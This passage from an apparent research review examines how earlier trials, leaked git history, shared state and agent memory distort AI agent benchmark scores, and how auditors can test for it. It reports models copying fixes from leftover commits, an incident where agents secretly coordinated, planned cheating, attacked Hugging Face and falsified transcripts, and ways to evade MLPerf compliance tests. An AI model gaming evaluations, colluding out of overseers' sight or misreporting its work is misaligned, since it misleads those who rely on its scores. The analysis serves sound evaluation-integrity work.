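Few of these experiments measure carry-over in a complete agent benchmark. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* gives some idea of how much infrastructure can matter there, although it did not test whether one run affected another. It ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, with six different limits on computing resources and kept the model, harness and tasks the same. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than with the strictest one.

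Part of the gain came from fewer crashes, as the share of infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5%. But many tasks that crashed under the strictest limit would have failed anyway. The larger benefit came from letting agents use memory-intensive approaches, such as installing big software packages. On SWE-bench, whose software repair tasks need fewer resources, giving agents five times as much memory raised the score by only 1.54 points.

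## Records of agent evaluations in which earlier trials left traces

Evidence that one agent's trial has affected another's comes mostly from records of real evaluations, such as transcripts, saved environments and developers' accounts of what went wrong. Few developers set out to measure carry-over, so these records often show that it happened but not how much it changed scores.

### Git history from earlier trials

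In its January 2026 guide, Anthropic discloses that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some tasks in internal evaluations by examining the git history from previous trials. The guide doesn't describe the setup, but a reused repository could produce this result as follows:

1. The harness gives trial A a repository that contains a bug. The agent fixes the bug and commits the change, which saves a snapshot of the files along with a short description.
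2. Before trial B, the harness switches the files back to the buggy version. The source code looks untouched, but the commit is still in the repository's hidden `.git` folder.
3. The agent in trial B searches the project's history and finds a recent commit about the same bug.
4. It reads the change and copies it.

Programmers often read a project's history to find out when a bug appeared, so an agent could come across an earlier trial's fix there without trying to cheat. Using a new container for each trial prevents this, provided the harness builds it from an image no agent has changed.

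Anthropic's guide doesn't give the number or rate of affected tasks or trials, or the scores with and without the old commits. Without these figures, nobody outside the company can calculate how much the leak raised Claude's scores.

A commit left by an earlier trial doesn't always help a later one. If the harness runs its hidden tests only after the agent has finished, the commit history shows what the earlier agent tried but not whether it passed, so a later agent that copies the commit may copy a mistake.

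### Leaks that are the same for every run

The best-measured leaks through git do not depend on an earlier trial. SWE-bench and related benchmarks use real bugs that programmers have since fixed, and some of their task images included the later commits with the fixes. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched transcripts covering 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks and found that Claude Opus 4 had viewed some future commits, but never the fix for its own task. For Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, Jain examined 731 transcripts of the later Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro (*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*). The model took the fix from the git history in 9% of them and found it online in 57%. Closing both routes lowered its score from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own Composer 2.5 from 74.7% to 54.0%. At the AI company Poolside,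 the SWE-bench Pro score of a model in training suddenly jumped 20%, to about 64%. Adams, Patankar and Martin traced the jump to the same kind of leftover history (*Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*).

A clean start doesn't prevent these leaks, because the answer is part of the state that the harness restores. They inflate scores without making one run depend on another. Cursor's remedy removes the `.git` folder, starts a new history with a single commit and brings back the original history only for scoring. It would stop both problems if a harness applied it before every trial.

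### A flaw that agents learned to use

Agents can also carry knowledge of a leak from one task to the next. *No Reset* (2026) studies agents that work through a series of tasks without a reset. In a pilot on SWE-bench Pro, a misconfigured container left the future commits in place. The agents learned from the early tasks to look for them, and by the third task their success rate was 100%.

The exploit never appeared when each task started fresh, because every reset erased what the agent had discovered. So the agents carried over knowledge of where to find answers, and each answer was already in its own task's repository. The resets therefore also hid a flaw in the benchmark. The researchers excluded the pilot from their results, and one misconfigured run can't show how often agents would learn such a trick elsewhere.

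### Websites and databases that keep changes

On a shared website, a perfectly honest run can change the correct answer to a later task. These made-up examples show how:

| What an earlier run did | Later task | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Bought a kettle | Report how many orders the account has placed | The agent counts correctly but fails, because the stored answer is one too low |
| Posted a comment | Post the same comment | An agent that does nothing passes |
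| Deleted a forum thread | Summarize the thread | No agent can pass |
| Changed a user's name | Find that user by name | The agent fails or needs extra steps |

The second example can arise when a grader checks only the final state of a page, because it can't detect who posted the comment. *WebArena* (2023), which introduced the benchmark, describes grading by functional correctness, meaning whether the task ends with the right result.

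WebArena has 812 tasks, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). WebArena-Verified, a later version, has the same number, and 374 of them (46%) require the agent to change something, according to figures in the *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026). The largest of the report's three models completed 274 of those 374 tasks, and the smallest completed 240.

An agent that completes more of these tasks will probably leave more intended changes on a site, although failed runs can change it too. If two agents took turns on one site, randomizing the order of their runs would therefore not cancel the carry-over between them.

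Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that does nothing passes 4.4% of WebArena's tasks. A developer could use this baseline to test for leftover changes by running a capable agent through the benchmark, skipping the reset and then running the do-nothing agent. Any rise above 4.4% would show how many more tasks passed because of changes left on the site, but not how many tasks had become harder or impossible.

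### How often harnesses reset websites

*The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* describes a routine that restores WebArena's containers before the next agent's evaluation, to erase changes such as an edited user profile. *Environment Maps* (2026), which tests whether a structured description of a website helps agents, also restores the containers before each evaluation run. Its three conditions scored 14.2%, 23.3% and 28.2% on WebArena's 812 tasks, and the resets kept changes made in one condition from reaching the next.

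Neither description specifies a reset before every task. If a harness restores the sites only once per pass, up to 811 tasks start on a site that earlier tasks may have changed. Software that orders WebArena's tasks by their dependencies can reduce this interference, but somebody has to identify the dependencies correctly, and an agent may also make changes that its task didn't require.

Between resets, *One Rollout Is All You Get* used the same order of tasks for every system and placed at least eight other tasks between two attempts at the same one. A fixed order makes a comparison easier to repeat, but the systems still create different histories, since one may complete a purchase that another doesn't.

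Resets can also go wrong if the harness connects to the wrong place after restoring the machine. In OSWorld, agents operate ordinary desktop software on a virtual machine. *Ouroboros* (2026), a paper about a coding agent that develops its own code, reports that a reset gave the virtual machine a new address while the working phase kept the old one. The developers fixed this by publishing and checking the address after every reset.

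WebArena's developers and users regard changes left over from earlier runs as a problem, but there seems to be no published comparison of scores with and without resets, so the size of the effect is unknown.

### The checklist item on leftover state

When Zhu and colleagues applied their Agentic Benchmark Checklist to ten popular benchmarks in 2025, nine passed the item on clearing old data and state before a new task. The exception was BIRD, which tests whether models can translate questions into database queries. Its harness did not open the database in read-only mode or restore it between runs, so a query that changed the data could affect later questions. Zhu and colleagues did not report any case where this changed a score.

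A pass on this item is fairly weak evidence. WebArena passed because it uses containers and clears their state between runs, but whoever runs the benchmark still has to do the resets and decide how often to do them. The general-assistant benchmark GAIA passed because its tasks don't modify the environment.

The checklist's text uses KernelBench as an example of failure because its harness left correct answers in GPU memory, but the detailed assessment marks it as passing because it evaluates kernels in separate processes. Separating kernels from one another is different from separating a candidate from the reference output, and a single yes-or-no item can't record both.

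### Scores before and after a missing reset

The customer-service benchmark τ-bench also passed the checklist item, because its harness rebuilds the database between runs. However, its grader leaves the reference solution in the agent's database. This fault affects only programs that read the database again after grading.

*When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* measures how much traces from earlier trials affected scores in its own harness, which scored each episode after the session ended. The study ran 4,320 episodes, covering every combination of 30 shop tasks, four agents, six simulated customers and two languages, with three repetitions of each. The harness recorded 4,194 database passes, but only 2,883 remained when the study replayed each agent's recorded actions in a clean database.

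The overall success rate, which also depends on what the agent tells the customer, fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. The correction lowered the agents' scores by different amounts, from 24 to 34 percentage points, and this changed which agent ranked first.

This is the clearest measured example of a missing reset in an agent benchmark, although the leftover state came from the grader and not from an earlier trial. The false passes could be corrected because the study's records included every tool call, so the databases could be reconstructed. With only the scores, the false passes would have been indistinguishable from real ones.

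τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, avoids the fault by replaying both the agent's actions and the reference solution in newly built environments. Replays can introduce errors of their own. A tool whose reply depends on the time may give a different reply on the second occasion. Some tools also differ in whether they save a change before or after reporting an error, so a replay can fail or credit the agent with a result it didn't produce. The study therefore compared the tools' replies as well as the final databases.

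### Starting from someone else's failed attempt

Leftover files from an earlier attempt at the same task could help the next agent or mislead it. In *SWE-Residual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the earlier attempt looks finished but is wrong. They had three inexpensive models attempt tasks from two coding benchmarks, DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench, and kept 198 final states that the models had submitted as complete but that failed the hidden tests.

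Five other models received the original request and one of these states, but no transcript of the earlier attempt and no warning that it had failed. On DeepSWE, the researchers added the old changes to the files without committing them, so an agent could see the unfinished work but not its history. The table compares success on the same DeepSWE tasks from a clean start and from the leftover work.

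| Model | Clean start | Failed attempt left in place |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 72.2% | 20.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 68.9% | 15.4% |
| GPT-6-Sol | 65.6% | 33.5% |
| Kimi-K2.8-Preview | 57.8% | 13.0% |
| Qwen-3.8-Flash | 51.1% | 30.6% |

Qwen-3.8-Flash moved from last place to second. On Terminal-Bench, where earlier trials could leave behind installed software and running programs, the five models lost between 20.6 and 34.9 points.

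The leftover work was often nearly right. The median inherited DeepSWE state already passed 98.4% of the hidden tests. But in 59% to 88% of the failed DeepSWE runs, the same tests failed at the end as at the start, even though the same models passed most of those tests from a clean start. Every agent looked at the inherited changes, and none discarded them and started again. In one run, Gemini-3.8-Flash inspected the old work, ran the package's own tests, saw them pass and submitted without editing a file.

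In 40% to 48% of runs, agents that started clean changed the files that an earlier attempt had missed. Agents that inherited the attempt changed those files in only 7% to 15% of runs, although they often opened them. Li and colleagues call this acceptance bias, because the agents that inherited the attempt treated it as a guide to what was left to do and didn't check it against the request.

Li and colleagues deliberately kept only failed attempts, so these losses don't show how a faulty reset would change an average score. A harness that failed to reset would also leave successful attempts in place. Suppose that an agent like Gemini-3.8-Flash follows another agent with the same 72.2% success rate, never damages finished work and completes 20% of the tasks that the first agent failed. The second agent would score about 78%, slightly more than from a clean start. If the first agent succeeded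 only 30% of the time, the second would score 44%.

The same missing reset could therefore raise or lower a score, depending on which agent went first. An agent may also spoil finished work that it inherits. Li and colleagues cite earlier research in which agents often made unnecessary changes to code even though someone had already fixed the reported problem.

### Agents that exchanged messages during an evaluation

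A reset between runs can't separate agents that work at the same time. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent attacks vulnerable software and retrieves a secret string as proof. Each agent was supposed to be isolated from the others, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board between July 8 and July 13.

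About 700 of these agents then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, rather than to steal answers. According to OpenAI, the main model behind the incident was an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release.

The messages made the trials dependent on one another. Some agents with the same task formed teams to solve it or cheat on it, so several attempts at one task could share a single idea. Earlier agents also passed information to later ones. About ten hours after the board started, an agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and received the founder's research notes. That agent then became a coordinator, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received assignments that traced back to it.

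Cooperation could also lower an agent's own score. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments meant to produce information for the group. Together the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone, so one agent's pass might reflect the work of dozens.

The agents also spread a mistaken belief about scoring. Within hours, they had found a general way to produce the correct string for any task, but they didn't simply submit it because they thought the scoring program would also check how they had obtained it. METR understands that OpenAI had not implemented this check, so the strings could have earned passes. Agents warned newcomers not to look at the answers. A wrong idea about the scoring program can therefore affect hundreds of runs in the same direction, just as a leaked solution can.

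Even a weak correlation matters in a group this large. If the results of 1,200 communicating agents had an intraclass correlation of 0.01, a value chosen only for illustration, the design effect would be about 13, and they would carry as much information as about 92 independent results. The standard formula assumes that every pair of agents is equally similar, which is unlikely when the agents have teams and a coordinator.

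Leaving the communicating agents out of the results wouldn't fully repair the score. The agents that began looking for a way to cheat had usually received an impossible task by mistake, so excluding them would remove a disproportionate number of impossible tasks and inflate the success rate. A better estimate would require rerunning every task with the agents properly separated.

### What the records leave out

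A transcript is good evidence when an agent must take a visible action to use what an earlier trial left behind. If the agent lists old commits, opens one and copies its contents, an analyst can follow each step. Tools that search many transcripts can find such cases but can also miss some. CAISI had people check every success it reported as cheating, but warns that its tool may have missed others.

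Many effects of an earlier run don't appear as suspicious commands in the later run's transcript. An agent that can't find a forum thread records a failed search, and the transcript doesn't show which run deleted the thread. If a warm cache makes a build faster, the agent may finish within the time limit without mentioning the cache. To detect these effects, a harness has to record the state at the start of each run as well as the agent's actions. It could save a fingerprint of the files and database and compare it with the intended starting state, although this would miss changes to any service the fingerprint leaves out.

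Records may also be wrong. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* cites a public report on an archive of τ-bench airline runs, in which the grader had added its own reference actions to the end of 1,523 of 2,334 records. In 58 records, a complete reference solution appeared although the agent had made no tool calls. Anyone who read only the list of actions would think the agent had solved the task.

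METR found that agents in the ExploitGym evaluation had falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning, along with the messages from the main board. The agents also communicated in other places, and the data lacked a small fraction of the relevant activity. Because the transcripts were long, the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyze them, which METR describes as often unreliable.

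The messages and transcripts clearly show that the agents communicated on a large scale. They are much weaker evidence that any particular agent worked alone, since it could have used a channel that nobody logged or copied an idea from another agent that had used one.

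## Studies of agents that are allowed to keep memory between tasks

Some evaluations let an agent keep notes from one task to the next and measure whether the notes help. The effect they measure is the same carry-over that other harnesses are designed to eliminate.

### How an agent's memory works

In most of these studies, the memory consists of text kept outside the language model, so the model itself doesn't change. Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, describe a cycle of two steps:

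answerᵢ = Gen(taskᵢ, memoryᵢ)

memoryᵢ₊₁ = Cur(memoryᵢ, taskᵢ, answerᵢ)

The generator, Gen, is a language model that answers task i with the current notes in its prompt. The curator, Cur, then decides which notes to add, correct or delete. The curator can be the same model as the generator, with different instructions. Some systems save more notes than fit in a prompt, so they retrieve only the entries most similar to the new task.

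The notes available for task 50 depend on the previous 49 tasks and on how the agent handled them, so an agent that passes task 50 might fail the same task if it came first. Three runs through a sequence of 812 tasks therefore give three independent observations of the agent's overall score, not 2,436 independent results.

### Scores with and without memory

In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers into an expression that equals 24. For 7, 7, 8 and 11, one answer is 8 × (7 + 7 − 11). Suzgun and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 100 of these puzzles. It solved 10% with a minimal prompt, 19% with fuller instructions and an empty memory, and 99% when it could keep notes. Early in the sequence, the model wrote a Python program that searches for a solution by brute force, then saved and reused it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept doing the arithmetic without a program and solved only 14%.

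The empty-memory test is important because gains from better instructions can look like learning. On 30 questions from AIME 2024, a high-school mathematics competition, GPT-4o's score rose from 20% to 40% with fuller instructions and saved notes. It scored 36.7% with the same instructions and an empty memory, so the notes added one correct answer.

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *LifelongAgentBench*, put records of recent successful runs in the prompt instead of edited notes. Their harness deletes each database task's tables before the next task starts. On these tasks, the small model Llama-3.1-8B scored 19% with no earlier runs, 41% with one and 78% with 64. The paper's tables disagree on its score with 16 earlier runs, with one giving 75% and another 61%, so the exact gain is uncertain. On operating system tasks, Llama's score rose from 43% to 50% with four earlier runs but was only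 44% with 64. The larger Qwen2.5-32B scored 82% on the database tasks without earlier runs and 71% to 77% with them.

*No Reset* compares the same tasks and graders with and without resets, in sequences of up to 40 tasks. On SWE-Bench Pro, the conversation and the agent's home directory carried over between tasks, but the harness restored the correct version of the code for each one. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stayed within a percentage point of their scores from separate sessions. DeepSeek v4 Pro lost 5.3 to 6.3 points in each of the study's three settings. All three models inspected 24% to 32% fewer files on SWE-Bench Pro, because they had already seen the code in earlier tasks.

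An agent can become less consistent even when its average score barely changes. GPT-5.4's average on SWE-Bench Pro fell by only 0.2 points, but the share of tasks it solved in all three attempts fell by 7.6 points.

### Saved methods and saved answers

*Evo-Memory* (Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues, 2025) illustrates two kinds of reuse with the equation 2x² + 3x − 1 = 0. An agent can save the solutions or the quadratic formula. If the next task changes the −1 to −2, the saved solutions are wrong, while the formula gives the correct ones, 0.5 and −2.

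The Game of 24 result is a fairly clear case of a model reusing a method. GPT-4o solved only 6% of the puzzles when Suzgun and colleagues pasted the most similar earlier puzzles and replies into its prompt unedited. This suggests that its 99% score came from the saved program rather than from old answers.

Wei and colleagues tested memory systems on ten datasets and found that their own system, ReMem, gained more on datasets whose tasks resembled one another (a correlation of 0.717 with one model and 0.563 with another). Similar tasks make both saved methods and saved answers more useful, so the correlation doesn't show which of them produced the gains.

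A stronger test builds the memory on one set of tasks and uses it on another. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) wrote notes from failures on 16 tasks and tested them on 86 others set aside in advance. Success rose by 9 to 17 points, even though the new tasks involved different customers and orders. The gain appeared only where the new tasks still produced the kind of failure the notes addressed. Before testing, *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?* (2026) also freezes what the agent has learned, so that the agent can't adapt to the test tasks as it works through them.

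Saved methods can be wrong too. In *No Reset*, one agent wrote a script that stopped after fetching 130 contacts, then reused it in later tasks. Across 1,574 runs, scripts with a fixed limit like this succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for scripts that checked whether they had retrieved everything. The agents chose which scripts to write, so the limit may not explain the whole difference.

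### Feedback between tasks

An agent that learns whether it passed a task can save verified solutions, but without that feedback it has to judge its own work. Suzgun and colleagues gave their curator no correct answers or grades. Zheng and colleagues gave feedback indirectly by letting only successful runs enter the memory. Wei and colleagues told the memory system whether each answer was correct. *HEAMS* (2026), which reuses the benchmark from Wei and colleagues, gives corrective feedback after each task and clears the conversation but keeps the memory.

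Feedback that helps an agent learn can also leak answers. *Just-in-Time Memory* (2026) grades tasks with the benchmark's own checker but updates the memory using a language model's assessment, which keeps the true grades out of the notes. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, supplied the true grades because they had found a language model's assessments too noisy. In one experiment they also gave the note writer the grading criteria, which can name the products that a correct answer must include. The agent never saw the criteria during a task, but notes based on them could reveal the answer if the same task came up again.

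### The effect of task order

Ye and colleagues tested two published memory methods on web tasks, running each experiment three times. With WebArena's tasks in their usual order, the method ReasoningBank raised GPT-5-mini's score from 54.8% to 56.3%, an increase that was not statistically significant. In two shuffled orders, the average score with ReasoningBank was 4.5 points below the score without memory.

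The usual order may have helped because it tends to start with easier tasks, which give an agent more successes to learn from. In two of the three task sets that Ye and colleagues plotted, the agent without memory passed about 75% of the early tasks and under 40% of those after number 150.

However, Ye and colleagues seem to have run the agent without memory only in the usual order. WebArena tasks also change the websites, so unless the harness restored the sites before every task, shuffling could have lowered the score even without memory. Running the agent without memory in each shuffled order would separate the effect of memory from the effect of changes to the sites.

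Starting with hard tasks can work better than starting with easy ones. When Wei and colleagues put hard tasks first, the average success rate of a simple retrieval method rose from 57% to 69%, and ReMem's rose from 77% to 81%.

The order of learning episodes can also change which method ranks first. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) changed only the order of five learning episodes and kept the test tasks, model settings and random seeds the same. A different method ranked first in each of the three orders tested.

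Some of the variation between sequences comes from randomness in the model's replies. For household tasks in the text-based environment ALFWorld, *Memory as a Controlled Process* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 1.8 points from task order and 1.1 from random sampling. *Lifelong Context Adaptation through Bidirectional Memory-Skill Learning* (2026) ran 600 ALFWorld tasks in four shuffled orders, each starting from an empty memory, and its agent scored between 57.5% and 63.8%. A simpler agent scored 56.2% in the original order, so a single shuffled run could have shown a gain of 1.3 to 7.7 points over it.

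Memory can make chance differences grow. On WebArena's map tasks, the website sometimes failed to load, and the agent estimated distances with a formula instead. When this happened to give the right answer, the agent saved the formula in its notes. Ye and colleagues found that the earlier the formula entered the notes, the more often the agent used it later.

### The dispute over legitimate reuse

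The case for counting reuse as ability starts from the fact that coding assistants and personal agents keep files and conversation history between tasks. *No Reset* argues that resetting them discards the state that determines how well they work. Someone choosing an agent for a year's work on one codebase needs to know whether it will learn the codebase, and a score from clean starts can't show that. Even a saved answer is valuable if the same request comes up again, because the customer gets a correct reply sooner and at lower cost. A rule against memory would penalize the agents that manage it best.

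The case against reuse is that people usually read a benchmark score as a forecast of how an agent will handle a new problem, and a saved answer is no evidence of that. If benchmark tasks resemble one another more than real tasks do, even a saved method will help less in practice than it did on the benchmark. Reuse also makes a comparison unfair when the other agents started without saved work, especially if nobody discloses the difference.

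Twinkle accepts that the time of 1.203 milliseconds, reached using stored eigenvectors, would be a real measure of speed for a service whose clients keep sending the same matrix. It also accepts that the number was false on a leaderboard meant to compare solvers that start without stored answers.

Stored answers are more useful when requests repeat more often. Suppose a service takes 30 milliseconds for a new matrix and 1.2 milliseconds for one it has seen. The average is about 4 milliseconds if 90% of requests are repeats and about 27 milliseconds if 10% are.

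### Separate cold-start and warm-start scores

Twinkle proposes that a benchmark which allows stored results should publish two figures, one for new inputs and one for inputs the program has already solved. Agent evaluations can make a similar distinction, but "with memory" can mean two things. For example, suppose an agent passes 40% of tasks without notes and 70% once it has notes from 50 tasks, with no improvement in between:

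| Score | Memory | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Cold start | Empty before every task | 40% |
| Whole sequence | Empty before the first task, then kept | 55% over 100 tasks, 67% over 500 |
| Warm start | Built on earlier tasks, then frozen | 70% |

The same agent gets a higher whole-sequence score when the sequence has more tasks, so a report has to give the sequence length. It also needs the cold-start score to credit a gain to memory. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that, without that score, a rising score could be due to a longer prompt or extra computation.

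*"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists four parts of a memory policy that evaluators should declare: how the harness presents past events to the model, what it keeps and retrieves, when it resets the memory, and how it reports failures. To compare language models, evaluators should give them all the same policy. To compare complete agents, they can let each use its own, but should then attribute the result to the whole agent and not to its model. The paper recommends separate leaderboard tracks for the two kinds of comparison.

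A single declared task order makes a result repeatable, but it may still favor one method. Ye and colleagues therefore recommend several runs and random orders. This is slow, because the tasks in each sequence have to run one after another.

### Agents with different histories

Even with separate scores, it is hard to compare agents whose memories come from different work. Suppose one agent built its notes from 1,000 shopping tasks and another from 1,000 coding tasks. If the first does better on new shopping tasks, it may be better at learning, or it may only have had more relevant practice.

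Giving both agents the same practice tasks in the same order only partly equalizes their memories. They will still succeed on different tasks, and if the memory keeps only successes, as in Zheng and colleagues' method, the weaker agent gets fewer examples. Copying one set of notes into both agents would make their memories identical, but the notes may suit one model better. Suzgun and colleagues had mixed results when they moved notes between models.

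The order in which a memory system processes records can affect which ones it later retrieves. *RoutePrism* (2026) tested this by giving a system the same records in different orders. One change of order altered the set of retrieved records for all 63 test queries, and another altered it for 43.

A warm-start score can also go out of date. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a study in which a language model repeatedly condensed an agent's notes. The notes helped at first, but as the model kept condensing them, performance fell below that of an agent with no memory. A warm-start score measured after 100 tasks may therefore be a poor guide to the same agent's performance after 1,000.

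## Audits that rerun a benchmark under changed conditions

Studies of agent memory compare scores with and without earlier experience, and an auditor can use the same kind of comparison to look for unintended carry-over. The auditor changes one condition that should not affect the score, reruns the benchmark and checks whether the score changes by more than chance would explain.

A rerun should change only one condition. For example, Union.ai's rerun of failed kernels couldn't show how many had failed because of a shared process, since the hardware and software might also have changed.

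### MLPerf's caching test

MLPerf Inference is a set of benchmarks from the industry group MLCommons that measure how fast computer systems run trained AI models. *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (Reddi, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) describes the first version. Each submitter brings its own hardware and software, and MLPerf supplies LoadGen, a program that sends inputs, called samples, to the system and measures its speed.

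LoadGen picks samples at random and can pick the same one twice. MLPerf's offline test gives the system at least 24,576 samples at once, so if the data set had 5,000 samples, about 80% of those picked would be repeats. A system that saved and reused its answers would do about a fifth of the work and could look almost five times as fast.

MLPerf banned saving answers for reuse because the share of repeated requests varies greatly between applications, and because a large system could store the answers to a whole data set. Real services do save answers, though. Google Translate gets the phrase "I love you" so often that it doesn't translate it from scratch each time.

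To check for caching, LoadGen runs the system once on samples that are all different and once on duplicates. A system that computes every answer should take about as long in both cases, so a clear speedup on the duplicates suggests that the system is caching results.

Caching can raise speed noticeably even if the system writes every reply afresh. In NVIDIA's *Qwen3-VL Embedding Cache A/B*, a model received 1,000 requests with images from a pool of 200. Saving the processed form of each image raised output speed by 16.4% in a single run. This is useful in a product, but MLPerf's original rules would forbid it because they also ban saving intermediate data.

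Duplicates can also run faster for legitimate reasons. The same input may stay in the processor's cache, which makes it quicker to read but saves no arithmetic. If the duplicated sample is a short sentence, a translation system will also finish sooner than it would on a mixture of short and long ones. An auditor can avoid this length effect by choosing duplicates with the same average length as the unique samples.

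The test can't detect answers that the system computes before timing starts. LoadGen has the system load the samples into memory and allows an untimed period for tasks such as compilation. A dishonest submitter's system could compute every answer during that period, as Twinkle's eigensolver did during its untimed calls, and would then be equally fast on unique and duplicated samples.

### Changing the seed, the data or the model

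LoadGen's random choices start from a fixed number called a seed, so every system gets the same sequence of samples. In one version of MLPerf's rules, the organizers announce the seed a week before the deadline. A submitter could use that week to tune a system to the sequence in practice runs, which would improve its result in the official run.

The alternate-seed test reruns the benchmark with other seeds and compares the speeds. A system that depends on the official sequence should slow down, but one that detects repeated samples would stay fast because every seed produces repeats. The speed of a system that follows the rules can also change a little, since a new seed changes which requests arrive close together.

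Replacing the data set can reveal that a submitter saved answers from the official data. The system must either compute new answers, which takes longer, or return old ones, which lowers its accuracy. Reddi and colleagues therefore compare speed and accuracy. The substitute samples have to be about as long and as difficult as the originals, or a system that follows the rules could fail.

*MLPerf-Inference Audit Guidelines* (Jiang, 2022) suggests changing the model. The auditor asks the submitter to remove a layer or add a connection, which should make the answers much worse but leave the speed about the same. If accuracy stays high, the answers probably didn't come from the modified model. The speed can change even in an honest submission, because the new layout may prevent an optimization that combined several layers.

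A system that computes its answers while loading the samples would pass all these tests, since it could do the same with a new seed, data set or model. To catch it, the auditor would have to time the loading period or read the code. Small gains can also escape notice. According to Jiang, MLPerf by convention treats a difference of 2% as material when an auditor reproduces a result, so a 1% gain from caching would fall within the tolerance.

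MLPerf submitters run the compliance tests themselves and upload the logs. To run a test, they put a file named `audit.config` in the folder from which the benchmark starts, and LoadGen switches to the test when it finds the file. A dishonest submitter's program could look for the same file and turn off its cache during the test. According to MLPerf's instructions, the tests are meant to find anomalies that need investigation and to complement audits by outsiders.

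### The first review and the tests in 2026

In MLPerf's first round, in October 2019, reviewers found about 40 issues in roughly 180 results from the closed division, where every submitter runs an equivalent model. MLPerf released 166 of those results. Automated checks found many of the issues, and only about three engineers had to review the submissions.

The issues included missed accuracy targets, slow responses, too few queries and misread rules. Reddi and colleagues don't mention caching among them, so the figures show that the review was useful but not how common caching was.

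The required tests have changed since then. According to Dell Technologies, compliance testing in round 2.1 covered accuracy, caching and tuning to the seed. For round 4.1, MLCommons' *Submission Rules* required two compliance runs in the closed division (three for the image classifier ResNet-50) and none in the open division.

In a table that MLPerf had online in 2025, only three of the 12 models require TEST04, the caching test: ResNet-50, the image generator Stable Diffusion XL and PointPainting, which detects objects in 3D. None of the language models requires it, perhaps partly because their inputs and outputs vary so much in length. The table doesn't require an alternate-seed test for any model.

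For round 6.0, MLCommons (2026) added two tests to the benchmark for GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight language model. The benchmark measures speed on summaries of medical articles and accuracy on harder questions, so a system could do well on the accuracy run and then give worse answers when timed. TEST07 checks accuracy on science questions while the system runs in its timed mode. TEST09 checks that the average output length in the speed benchmark is within 10% of the reference implementation's.

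Neither test checks for caching, so a system that saved and reused good replies could pass both. GPT-OSS 120B was also in round 6.1, whose results came out on September 16, 2026, according to AMD's *Posts tagged MLPerf* (2026).

Compliance tests remain part of the process. The folder layout in MLCommons' *Submission Generation* still includes their logs. MLCommons (2026) also planned to accept results at any time for a newer benchmark, MLPerf Endpoints, while keeping peer review and audits. But the 12-model table predates both 2026 rounds, so it doesn't show whether ResNet-50 or the other two models still need the caching test.

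### Five comparisons for other harnesses

An auditor can apply the same approach to almost any harness with five comparisons:

1. **Fresh and reused processes.** Start a new process for each call, then make the same calls in one process that stays open.
2. **First and later calls.** In one process, time the first call on an input, a second call on the same input and a call on a new input of the same size.
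3. **Original and shuffled order.** Run the tasks in their usual order and in several random ones, with the same starting state each time.
4. **Serial and parallel execution.** Run the tasks one at a time, then several at once.
5. **A planted marker.** Leave a harmless, unique string in one run and search for it in the next.

Each comparison can miss a real channel, and each can give a positive result for an innocent reason:

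| Comparison | Can detect | Can miss | Innocent cause of a positive result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh and reused processes | Answers or altered functions in process memory | Files that both kinds of process can read | Startup and compilation time |
| First and later calls | Answers saved during the first call | Answers saved before the first timed call | Library setup or a warm hardware cache |
| Original and shuffled order | Damage or help from particular earlier tasks | A leaked file that helps equally in any order | A change in server load between the two tests |
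| Serial and parallel execution | Messages or shared data between simultaneous runs | Files from earlier runs that are present in both conditions | Less memory or processor time for each run |
| Planted marker | A place that one run can write to and another can read | A warm cache or a deleted record | A copy of the marker in the second run's instructions |

The first comparison is more informative if both processes have finished their setup. The auditor can first give the fresh process an untimed call on an unrelated input, so the main remaining difference is whether the process has seen the test input before.

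The three calls in the second comparison help distinguish setup time from stored answers. Suppose the first call on matrix X takes 500 milliseconds. If a second call on X and a call on a new matrix Y both take 100 milliseconds, the extra 400 in the first call were probably setup. If the second call on X instead takes 1 millisecond and the call on Y takes 100, the program has probably saved its answer for X. That explanation is even more likely if the hardware cache was flushed before each call.

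For the order test, the auditor should alternate between runs in the original task order and runs in a shuffled order, so that changes in the machine's speed affect both. Comparing only average scores can hide an effect, because a new order may help one task and hurt another. If task 12 fails whenever task 7 runs before it, the auditor can run just those two tasks from a clean start.

Parallel runs compete for memory and processor time even if they never exchange information. Tighter resource limits lowered an agent's score in Anthropic's tests, so this competition alone could produce a false alarm. One solution is to fill the machine's other slots during the serial test with dummy programs that use as much memory and processor time as real runs but contain no useful information.

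Each comparison tests the noninterference condition for a small sample of histories. A difference in scores is a reason to investigate, and the auditor can then repeat the comparison with the suspected channel closed. If deleting a shared folder between runs makes the difference disappear, the folder is probably the cause.

### Planting and finding a marker

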